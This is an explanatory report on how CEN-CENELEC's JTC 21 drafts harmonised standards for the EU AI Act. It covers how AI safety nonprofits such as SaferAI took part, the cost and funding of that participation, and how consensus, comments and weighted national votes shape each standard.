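# Safety nonprofits in the drafting of European harmonised standards for the AI Act

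## What are harmonised standards, and who writes them for the AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, banning a few practices, setting detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and placing light duties or none on most others. The law states the high-risk requirements in broad terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which private standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The standards for the AI Act are written by JTC 21, a joint committee of two such organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Its experts come from large and small companies, research, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations, including a few from AI safety nonprofits, most prominently SaferAI.

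### What the law asks of high-risk systems

A system counts as high-risk if it could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act defines the class by two lists. Annex III names sensitive uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and the running of critical infrastructure. Annex I names existing EU product laws, on medical devices for example, and brings in AI that serves as a safety component of such a product or is itself the product. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In outline they are these:

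- Article 9: a risk management system, through which the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests whether the measures work.
- Article 10: quality criteria for the data that train, validate and test the system, including checks for bias.
- Article 11: technical documentation from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
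- Article 12: automatic logging of events, so that someone can later trace what the system did and when it posed a risk.
- Article 13: information that lets the deployer, the organisation using the system, understand its capabilities and limits.
- Article 14: human oversight, so that people can monitor the system and override its outputs.
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness against errors and faults, and cybersecurity, each at a level appropriate to the system.
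- Article 17: a quality management system, meaning the written procedures by which the provider's organisation keeps all of the above in order.

An engineer could not build a product from this list. Article 15 gives no accuracy figure for a program that ranks job applicants, and Article 14 does not settle what an override button must do. This is deliberate and typical of EU product law. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, explains that the legislation defines the essential requirements and technical standards define concrete ways to meet them. The articles are general because they must cover both medical devices and recruitment software, and must still apply as the technology changes. A committee can also revise a standard more easily than Parliament and Council can amend a regulation.

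The Joint Research Centre concedes that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds or oversight measures for every system. It asks instead for clear requirements on processes and outcomes, with criteria that someone else can verify. The legislator therefore leaves details to the committee, which in turn leaves some of them to the provider. Almost every clause raises the question of how much the committee should settle itself.

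### Presumption of conformity

Companies pay attention to harmonised standards because of Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the Act's requirements. This presumption of conformity applies only once the Commission has "cited" the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. It also applies to a requirement only to the extent that the standard covers it, so a cited standard includes an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the Act.

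Following a standard is voluntary. A provider may instead develop its own method and show that it satisfies Article 9. According to the European Commission's public answers on standardisation, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden to the authorities, who must disprove conformity. For example, if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has followed a cited risk management standard and kept the records, an inspector who doubts the product has to show where it falls short of the law. If the company has used an in-house method, it has to persuade the inspector that the method was good enough, without an agreed benchmark to refer to. Most legal departments will prefer to follow the standard, and customers may well ask for it by name.

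Some manufacturers have even less choice. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it has applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, adds a condition for self-assessment of products that contain high-risk AI. The manufacturer must also have applied either harmonised standards covering all of the Act's requirements for the AI system itself or "common specifications", which are substitute rules that the Commission can adopt on its own.

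Under the same amendment, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. On the wording of Article 40(1) alone, the effect of the quality management standard is less certain than that of the others, because the presumption of conformity applies to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 17, which requires a quality management system, is in Section 3. Adam Leon Smith nonetheless described the standard, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, as intended to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The 2026 amendment is consistent with his description, since it orders the Commission to request further standards that support a presumption for both sections.

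### From the Commission's request to the committee

A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request, a formal order that lists the standards the European Commission wants and what they must cover. The Commission issued the first request for AI in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) replaced it on 23 June 2025, aligned the request with the final law and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The current request expires on 28 February 2027.

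Both versions of the request list the same ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking a system against the Act. An annex requires the standards to help eliminate or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to include, where applicable, testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". CEN and CENELEC must also report on how they enabled small firms and "societal stakeholders" to take part, which gives civil society groups at least a basis in the text for asking to be included. The request covers only high-risk systems. General-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks, fall under a separate chapter of the Act, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not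 requested any standards for them.

European committees often adopt finished texts from ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, and the Commission generally prefers that they do. For the AI Act, however, the request allows a standard to be based on an international one only if that text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. According to the Joint Research Centre, existing international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses the technology, whereas the Act protects the people the technology affects. The Commission gives ISO/IEC 42001, a widely known standard for AI management systems, as an example of a text whose goals and definitions do not fit. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own standards on risk management and quality management, which gave the people who took part in the drafting much more to decide than adopting finished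 texts would have.

CEN and CENELEC are the European Committee for Standardization and its counterpart for electrical engineering. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany. Seven of these countries, including the United Kingdom, are outside the EU. The two organisations set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, and Danish Standards runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's page on the committee. JTC 21's remit is wider than the AI Act, and one of its published standards sets out competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and was preparing another 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

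The committee divides its work among five working groups, which an earlier sheet from Portail Qualité lists by name:

- WG 1, the strategic advisory group
- WG 2, operational aspects
- WG 3, engineering aspects
- WG 4, foundational and societal aspects
- WG 5, joint standardisation on cybersecurity for AI systems

WG 2 handles risk management, the subject on which the safety nonprofits' part is easiest to follow. Within a working group, a smaller project team drafts a single document and works through the comments on it.

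Each participating country's standards body has a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21, settles the national position and nominates experts. Luxembourg's has 28 delegates, and Germany has one just for WG 2. Individual experts normally join the European work by applying to a national body, while some European organisations take part in their own name as partners or liaisons. The next section describes both routes. Commission officials also attend the meetings. They tell the groups whether a text is moving away from what the law requires, but they do not draft.

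### The stages of a standard

A harmonised standard passes through drafting, Enquiry, Formal Vote, Commission assessment and citation, in that order. The first to get most of the way was EN 18286, on quality management. (The prefix "EN" marks an adopted European standard and "prEN" a draft.)

When the working group finishes a draft, the text goes to Enquiry. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on it and send comments, and they run a public consultation open to anyone. The Enquiry for prEN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. According to Smith, seventeen partner and liaison organisations could also comment. The committee then works through the comments and normally puts a final text to the national bodies in the Formal Vote.

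CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the two bodies' technical boards adopted for the AI Act standards in October 2025. Under these measures, a standard can skip the last step, the Formal Vote, if its Enquiry vote is positive. Comments from the Enquiry are then held over for the next version of the standard. This is a significant change for anyone whose main chance to object is a written comment. The quality management standard still went through an approval vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

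After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act and cites its reference in the Official Journal only if it finds that the standard reflects the law. Until that citation, a company can buy and follow the standard but gets no presumption of conformity.

### The standards and where they stand

The table lists the main documents. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list shows EN 18286 as published and every other entry as under development. Catalogue records also give a start date for the Enquiry on three drafts: risk management (iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*), cybersecurity (CEN's *prEN 18282*) and logging (CEN's *prEN 18229-1*). The latest official overview is the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026. It still lists one standard as published and the rest as in development.

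| Number | Subject | Article served | Latest recorded status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Published July 2026; citation not confirmed |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
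| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision systems | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | 43 | In development |

Sources give different dates for EN 18286. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body, reported that it was published on 24 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. The Parliament's research service puts publication in October, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the standard as "in force" from 14 October. The October dates probably refer to a later formal step. Neither October date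 establishes that the Commission has cited the standard, which is required for the presumption of conformity.

The numbering has also changed. In 2025 the "trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 it had three parts, one each on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the Luxembourg list no longer showed a part on accuracy and robustness. Older commentary on "prEN 18229-1" may therefore mean the earlier combined text, and the risk management draft of May 2026 still uses that document's former title.

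DIN opened the German and English version of that risk management draft to public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The draft's forecast publication date of 30 March 2027 falls a month after the Commission's request expires, so the Commission may have to extend the request or replace it again.

The Act's obligations for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment, which gives the late arrival of standards as one of its reasons, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same two dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers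 of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the risk management standard appears at the end of March 2027, the Commission will have about eight months to assess and cite it before the December 2027 date.

Standards work appeals to nonprofits worried about dangerous AI because a single clause can change what many companies do without an amendment to the law. If a standard required providers to set their limits on tolerable risk before testing a system, for example, that would become ordinary practice among companies that want the presumption of conformity. A weak clause would spread just as easily and give the companies that follow it the same legal protection.

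## Which safety nonprofits joined the committee, and how did they get in?

JTC 21 does not take organisations as ordinary members. A nonprofit can place an expert in a national delegation, obtain liaison status from CEN and CENELEC, or work through one of four "Annex III organisations", which receive EU money to represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms. (The name refers to an annex of the EU's standardisation regulation, not to Annex III of the AI Act.)

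Two groups concerned with severe risks from AI have documented links to the committee's work: SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, and AI Standards Lab, which writes material for standards bodies. SaferAI's representatives attended the committee's Copenhagen plenary in November 2025 as part of national delegations, according to the December 2025 issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces with a JTC 21 task group. Koen Holtman of AI Standards Lab appears to have entered the same way.

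Other safety nonprofits may have joined too. The committee does not publish a list of its experts, and even its internal platform shows only which national body appointed each one, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. A safety researcher in a national delegation could therefore easily escape public notice. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, still counted the committee's composition among the unresolved issues in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026.

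### The three routes

The table draws mainly on *Ongoing and past projects*, in which ANEC, the Annex III organisation for consumers, explains to other civil society groups how to take part.

| Route | Who admits the expert | Working documents | Drafting and comments | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National delegation | A national standards body | Yes | Drafts in working groups; comments through the mirror committee | The national body votes, after the mirror committee settles its position |
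| Liaison organisation | CEN and CENELEC admit the organisation, which sends a representative | Yes | May submit technical contributions and comment on drafts; attends mostly as an observer | None |
| Annex III organisation | The organisation chooses its own representatives | Yes | May contribute, comment and give an opinion on whether to adopt a standard | None |

The national route starts with membership of a mirror committee. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in *Standard Setting*, report that national committees typically charge a participation fee. The rules differ by country, and some bodies penalise absence. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC said that national consumer groups had lost their good standing by missing meetings, and that the national bodies then disregarded their contributions. She was interviewed for *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of civil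 society's role in AI standards.

A nonprofit that joins only the mirror committee can influence one country's position but does not write any of the text. To take part in the writing, it has to ask the national body to nominate its expert to a JTC 21 working group. The national body can also include the expert in its delegation to the full committee, which takes the main decisions on each standard.

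A delegate to the full committee presents the national position, but a code of conduct requires experts in working groups to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole. Pouget and colleagues point out that this may mean setting aside the preferences of whoever pays the experts' salary and travel. An expert from SaferAI therefore does not formally speak for SaferAI when drafting. The draft moves to the next stage when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach a consensus. One expert can slow a clause down by objecting but cannot veto it.

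Some experts go on to lead a project, which means taking charge of one document and guiding it through the comments. James Gealy of SaferAI became co-project leader of the risk management standard. His public profiles do not explain how the working group chose him, but interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute suggest that early and regular participation helps. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC in the committee, advised newcomers to contribute as early as possible, while the work is less critical, because colleagues otherwise disregard them when the important decisions come. Civil society representatives also said that they had to attend all or nearly all meetings to keep their credibility.

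National membership can also lead to work at ISO and IEC, which is useful for a group interested in advanced AI. Gealy edits an ISO/IEC document on benchmarking and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for advanced language models, according to the AI Standards Hub page *James Gealy*. The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems, so the international committee may be a better place for a safety nonprofit to pursue some of its main concerns.

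Liaison status gives an organisation a seat in its own name, but it is hard to get. Under the 2021 rules that the Ada Lovelace Institute examined, an applicant needed representatives in at least four CEN-CENELEC member countries, and these had to be businesses or organisations rather than individuals. Among the civil society groups at the institute's workshop that had relevant expertise but were not involved in JTC 21, fewer than a quarter met this condition. The study's author had applied unsuccessfully in 2021 on behalf of a student-led nonprofit. A young think tank without member organisations abroad would have had the same problem.

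The number of liaisons has nevertheless grown. In 2023, the institute's interviewees could name only one, ForHumanity, which specialises in independent audits of AI systems. By May 2024, ETUC's newsletter listed four bodies as NGOs: ForHumanity, Equinet, the 5Rights Foundation and Adra-e. Some liaisons are not campaigners. In September 2025, ETUC reported that AIRISE, a group of 14 organisations promoting AI in manufacturing, had also gained liaison status.

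No safety nonprofit could realistically become an Annex III organisation, because the Commission funds only one per category of interest and an applicant needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states. But an individual can work for one of the four existing organisations. One of them, ANEC, has the right to send a representative to any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group, and its own working group on digital society briefs the experts it sends. The expert would speak for consumers, so a concern such as loss of control over advanced AI would have to relate to consumer protection in some way.

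The Annex III route can also help experts enter through the national one. In 2025 ANEC set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries. According to ETUC's June 2025 newsletter, the aim was to prepare them for their national mirror committees. ANEC evidently wanted allies in the national bodies, which have a vote.

In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form small groups to finish the six most delayed drafts. These groups were to consist of "already active experts", as ETUC reported the following month, and the full working groups would see the texts afterwards for final comments. A nonprofit that joined a mirror committee that autumn could still comment, but was unlikely to help write those six documents.

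### How SaferAI entered

SaferAI started in 2023, according to its funding page on Manifund, a website where donors fund nonprofit projects. Its founder, Siméon Campos, previously co-founded EffiSciences, which runs training in responsible AI. Besides its work on standards, SaferAI researches ways to quantify AI risks, particularly from the use of language models in cyberattacks, and rates leading AI developers on how well they manage risk.

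The date SaferAI joined JTC 21 is not public. On 24 April 2024, SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute held a workshop in Brussels on the planned code of practice for general-purpose AI. Several of the roughly 50 participants also worked in JTC 21, according to ETUC. SaferAI was therefore in contact with committee members by then, but this does not prove that it was a member itself.

By April 2025, Campos was a technical expert at CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC, according to *Siméon Campos* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). The biography doesn't name the committee, but JTC 21 is the obvious candidate. SaferAI therefore probably joined between its founding in 2023 and spring 2025.

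SaferAI's national body is also unknown. The French body, AFNOR, is a natural guess because the conference biography places SaferAI in France, but neither that biography nor Gealy's public profiles mention AFNOR. ETUC's account of the Copenhagen plenary refers to "national delegations" without naming a country. The plural could mean that SaferAI's people sat with more than one country, or only that several nonprofits attended this way.

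Two people, Gealy and Campos, link SaferAI to the committee. Gealy, its head of standardisation, works on the risk management standard. He spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and worked on the testing and launch of spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station, according to *James Gealy*, his profile on the OECD's AI policy website. The space industry has more settled safety methods than AI does. Campos has a broader role as founder and public advocate. *Siméon Campos*, his profile on the same website, lists him as a board member rather than chief executive, and as a technical expert at CEN-CENELEC.

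SaferAI told Manifund that it had several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field but could not publish a detailed list. Campos was taking no salary and lived on other grants. SaferAI planned to spend its next $300,000 on machine learning researchers, a salary for Campos, more hours from senior part-time staff and a pool of research assistants, and it estimated that it could use more than €2 million in total. Adam Gleave, who had a budget to distribute through the site, gave SaferAI most of the roughly $125,000 he had left. He praised its work on risk management and standards but worried that its inexperienced leaders had taken on too many kinds of project at once.

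None of these figures separates out the cost of the work in JTC 21. The undisclosed donors are also awkward for a group that helps write quasi-legal rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, asked in its complaint to the Ombudsman that all experts' affiliations be made public and that consultants name their clients. SaferAI discloses Gealy's affiliation and role, which is more than the committee requires, but does not name all its donors.

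### AI Standards Lab and other safety groups

Holtman was involved in the committee by May 2024, when Working Group 2 was planning a "risk catalogue", an annex to the risk management standard that would list sources of AI risk, the harms they could cause and possible countermeasures. He wrote a style guide for people who wanted to contribute entries. ETUC's newsletter put "(NL)" after his name, which suggests that he belonged to the Dutch delegation, but did not mention his employer. Pouget and colleagues give his affiliation as AI Standards Lab.

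The guide gave people outside JTC 21 a way to contribute without a nomination or a fee. Experts on the committee could share it freely with outsiders, who could write catalogue entries together and pass them to an expert with access to submit as a technical contribution. AI Standards Lab describes its work in much the same way in a listing on the website of Effective Altruism, a movement that directs money and careers towards causes it considers especially important. The listing describes a virtual lab whose members write up current risk management practice for direct inclusion in standards. The lab probably used the channel its own expert had described, but the newsletter does not identify the contributors.

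Contributors who came in this way had no say over what happened to their text. The working group later took the catalogue out of the standard and set the contributions aside to save time. ETUC reported that the group planned to return to them in 2026 as a separate project.

The Future of Life Institute, a large nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, runs the website that hosts *Standard Setting*, a public guide to the process. Tekla Emborg, who co-wrote the guide, is a policy researcher at the institute. There is no documented case of the institute or The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, taking a seat on the committee. Neither appears among the partner and liaison organisations in ETUC's newsletters of May 2024 and June 2025, or among the active civil society groups that the Commission named to the Ombudsman. These lists rule out a seat in either organisation's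 own name, but they do not cover national delegations, so someone from either nonprofit could have joined as an individual expert.

### Rights, consumer and labour groups

Most of the nonprofits in JTC 21 have purposes other than AI safety. They joined to protect particular groups of people from harms that AI systems already cause or could soon cause, such as discrimination in hiring or unsafe products for children.

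| Organisation | Main concern | Route |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Severe AI risk and risk management | National delegation, country not public |
| AI Standards Lab (Koen Holtman) | AI safety standards | Probably the Dutch delegation |
| ANEC | Consumers | Annex III |
| ETUC | Workers | Annex III |
| ECOS | Environment | Annex III |
| SBS | Small firms | Annex III |
| 5Rights Foundation | Children's rights online | Liaison |
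| Equinet | Equality and non-discrimination | Partner or liaison |
| ForHumanity | Independent audits of AI | Liaison |
| Algorithm Audit | Auditing of algorithms | Not stated |

The four Annex III organisations differ greatly in how active they are. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that ANEC had experts in every working group, while ECOS seemed only to monitor the standards. ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. An expert from SBS, which represents small businesses, chairs Working Group 2, where SaferAI does its main work.

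Safety nonprofits and rights groups can want the same clauses, such as strict limits on the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions, but their expertise differs. Equinet, the network of Europe's equality bodies, knows discrimination law, while SaferAI studies how to estimate the probability and scale of harm. The Act's high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, are much closer to Equinet's field. SaferAI's strongest claim to a place on the committee was its knowledge of risk management methods, which apply to any kind of system.

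### What it costs to take part

The most detailed evidence on how much time the work takes comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews, which involved only a few people and took place before the most intense phase of drafting. Saint-Aubin estimated that each standard took two to ten hours a month for meetings, reading and comments, with ten hours needed when experts were resolving comments on a draft. A standard usually took two to five years, and closer to five in a new field such as AI. JTC 21 has about ten drafts under way for the AI Act, so by these estimates an expert following all of them would need 20 to 100 hours a month. The institute concluded that an organisation would probably need more than one full-time person to participate actively in every relevant standard.

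Few civil society groups can spare the time to take part. When the institute polled organisations that had relevant expertise but did not participate, none was certain it could find the time, and most were certain they could not. Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, said that missing a single meeting could leave a newcomer unsure which proposal was under discussion. She also called the jargon a real barrier.

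Saint-Aubin's upper estimate now looks too low for the busiest drafts. According to ETUC, a committee draft of the risk management standard received more than 1,300 comments in 2025, and the quality management draft more than 1,100. At an average of five minutes each, discussing 1,300 comments would take about 108 hours. The working group then had to go through more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions. JTC 21 asked its participants in 2025 how much time they spent on the work, but it circulated the results only internally.

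Travel adds to the burden. An expert attending the plenaries and the face-to-face meetings on risk management and trustworthiness in person between February and July 2024 would have gone to Dublin, Paris, Berlin, Rome, Bath and Brussels. Experts can sometimes attend online, as they could for the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, Norway. CEN and CENELEC do not pay experts for their time, and Pouget and colleagues note that experts do not get their travel costs back by default.

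Large companies can meet these demands more easily than a nonprofit can, but the same demands gave a small organisation with one committed specialist an unusual opening. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, and the group working on datasets was still short of contributions. A nonprofit that could offer a trained engineer for years at a time could supply expertise the committee badly needed. This probably helps explain how an organisation founded in 2023 came to co-lead one of the central standards, though no one involved has confirmed it publicly.

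### Who pays

EU support goes mainly to organisations with an official mandate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission put its average yearly operating grants at €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, with a further €1.65 million in action grants for SBS. These sums cover all their standardisation work, from household appliances to machinery, not just AI. The Commission also acknowledged that the four still struggle with long procedures, the cost of participation and a lack of standardisation skills.

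Other EU money goes to the standards bodies. EISMEA's *Support to Standardisation activities performed by CEN and CENELEC* (2025), a call for proposals from the EU agency for innovation and small firms, named the two organisations as the eligible beneficiaries. The same agency helped AFNOR develop training materials for current and future members of JTC 21. The training might help newcomers from nonprofits, but it does not pay anyone's salary.

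The most relevant source of funding for an individual expert is StandICT, an EU-funded fellowship programme for people who work on digital standards. Its fellowships can support work in national delegations, and several have gone to experts on the AI Act standards. In StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21*, one fellow listed the risk management and cybersecurity drafts as the fellowship's main priorities. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* lists Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, both from Germany, among the fellows involved in the risk management draft. In StandICT.eu's *EU Aligned Contributions to SC27 and SC42*, Matthieu Grall, an independent expert in France, reported contributing to the drafts on bias and risk management. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in 2023 that the Commission use these grants to bring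 in more people from civil society.

Private foundations have filled part of the funding gap. ANEC paid for its AI task force with a grant from the European AI & Society Fund, and the Mercator Foundation financed an earlier 2022–2024 project on AI standards that ANEC ran with BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The safety groups turned to donors with a specific interest in advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, recommended a $200,000 grant to AI Standards Lab for work on standards and risk management frameworks, according to the foundation Good Ventures. That is more than half of ETUC's average yearly EU grant for standardisation across all fields.

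## How much weight did nonprofits have in votes and comments?

Only national standards bodies vote on the AI Act standards, so a safety group that wants to affect the vote must persuade the other members of a national mirror committee, many of whom work for companies. It can influence the wording more directly in the working groups that write the text, which decide by consensus and where an expert from a small nonprofit can argue alongside one from Microsoft.

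### From the working group to the national vote

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for national bodies, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The group must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. The convenor, the expert who runs the working group, does much of the judging of whether an objection is sustained and whether the objector speaks for an important interest.

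Committee members describe the consensus rule more loosely. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, Gornet (2025) reports interviews with 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. Gornet had joined the French national body and attended meetings of Working Group 4, which handles foundational and societal aspects. One interviewee defined consensus as "systemic acceptability", another as a lack of sustained opposition. Two put a sufficient majority at roughly two-thirds or 70% of countries, but Gornet calls this threshold highly theoretical. The interviewees agreed that an objector must have good reasons and explain them.

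Consensus helps a nonprofit that knows its subject. If its expert shows that a proposed test would miss a serious failure, the working group has to answer the argument, whoever the expert works for. But consensus also makes it easier to block a demanding clause than to add one. One of Gornet's interviewees said that the largest technology companies share an interest in having no standards, or empty ones. A company with that aim needs only enough allies to prevent agreement, while a safety nonprofit that wants strict limits on risk has to win agreement for them.

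The full committee makes decisions through national delegations. At the opening and closing meetings of a plenary, only the head of each delegation may speak, though they can give the floor to a colleague. Each country works out its position beforehand, usually at monthly meetings of its national body. If a nonprofit's expert loses the argument there, the head of delegation will present the opposite view at the plenary. One interviewee told Gornet that "everything is decided at the coffee break" and that plenaries only confirm it.

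At the Enquiry and the Formal Vote, a national body can approve, disapprove or abstain. It can't split its vote when its mirror committee is divided, so the result doesn't show whether a minority wanted a stricter text. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the common rules for standards work, every member, including any that was outvoted, must adopt a European standard as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

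### Which countries decide

CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries, but not all of those members decide on the AI Act standards. In 2022 the EU amended its standardisation regulation, Regulation 1025/2012, to reserve certain decisions for national bodies in the European Economic Area (EEA). Among CEN's members, that means those from the 27 EU countries plus Norway and Iceland. According to Gornet, the Commission wanted to prevent undue influence from outside the area.

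The change has applied since 9 July 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC (2023), whose technical boards agreed unanimously on how to carry it out while keeping all members closely involved. CEN's *Voting policy* names the decisions it covers:

- whether to accept or refuse a standardisation request from the Commission
- whether to accept new projects needed to fulfil the request
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting European standards

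CEN has one set of approval criteria for ordinary standards and another for standards the Commission has requested. The second set applies to the AI Act standards, so a guide to CEN voting written before July 2023 may give the wrong rule. The January 2026 edition of the regulations also removed special provisions for joint committees such as JTC 21 from the clause on requested work.

The amendment matters most for groups based in the United Kingdom. Gornet counted 20 British experts among the 218 people registered with JTC 21's Working Group 4, behind only France with 49 and Germany with 25. A nonprofit can still join through the British standards body and help write the text. But even if it persuades the whole British mirror committee that a draft is too weak, it gains no vote on whether the draft becomes a harmonised standard. SaferAI has not made public which national body it works through,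 so outsiders cannot tell whether its experts could influence a deciding vote.

### A worked vote

Votes are weighted so that a large country's vote counts for more than a small one's, and an annex to the regulations lists each country's weight. The example below shows how much the differences matter, using rounded 2025 populations in place of the official weights. It also uses the EU Council's voting test, under which a proposal normally passes if 55% of the countries support it and those countries contain 65% of the population. CEN's own weights and thresholds may give somewhat different results.

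Suppose all 29 EEA members vote on a risk management draft. A nonprofit wants them to reject it because the clause on residual risk (the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions) is too weak. Under the borrowed test, the draft fails if at least 14 countries oppose it, or if the opposing countries contain more than 35% of the population.

| What the nonprofit does | Countries voting no | Share of population | Result if everyone else votes yes |
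|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades Germany | 1 of 29 | 18% | Draft passes |
| Persuades Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg | 3 of 29 | Just under 3% | Draft passes |
| Comments as a liaison organisation | None | None | Draft passes |

None of these efforts can stop the draft alone, so their value depends on how other countries vote. Germany and France together have about 33% of the population, so if only they voted no, they would narrowly fail to block the draft. Adding Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg would bring the opposition to 36%, which is enough to block it. The three small countries would also be decisive if eleven others opposed the draft, because 14 opposing countries are enough to block it.

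The table understates how hard it is to persuade a large delegation. France's 49 experts in Working Group 4 share one national position, and a newcomer from a nonprofit is one voice among them. In a small country with only a few active experts, one well-prepared person could influence the position much more. But the nonprofit would need allies in three such countries, and their combined weight would usually be small.

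A liaison organisation cannot vote, but it can take its argument to national delegations that can. If three national bodies adopt its comment, the drafters risk losing three votes by rejecting it. Civil society experts told Gornet that they work this way, forming alliances with one another and sometimes with academics and small companies. One described sharing strategy informally while trying to stay independent.

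Even a large delegation has to approve or reject the entire document, so it can't use its vote to fix a single clause. A country that likes most of a draft will hesitate to reject it over one paragraph when companies are waiting for the standard. The possibility of a negative vote is probably more useful than the vote itself, because it gives the drafters a reason to settle the dispute before the vote.

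### What happens to a comment

A comment on a draft usually goes on a standard form. The commenter identifies the clause, explains the problem and proposes replacement wording, and the drafting group records its response in the last column. The proposed wording is important because a nonprofit that writes only "this clause does not protect people adequately" leaves the group to work out a solution, and a busy group may note the complaint without changing the clause.

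At the Enquiry stage, most comments pass through a national body. SBS's *How are standards drafted*, a guide for small businesses, explains that the national members collate the views they receive and the technical committee then analyses them. The national mirror committee can therefore decide not to forward a nonprofit's comment, and the European group can reject one that is forwarded. Partner and liaison organisations can bypass the national bodies, but no country's vote backs their comments.

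The European group can accept a comment, accept part of it or reject it. A commenter who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider, as happened hundreds of times with the risk management draft. An expert who attends the meetings can explain the comment, offer a compromise and object if the response doesn't address the comment. Outside commenters have only the written form to make their case, unless someone at the meetings argues for them.

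According to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*, the working group's convenor and any editing committee finalise the text before a Formal Vote, and the technical committee approves it. CEN allows no technical changes between that vote and publication, so a comment must be accepted before the vote to affect the standard's technical content.

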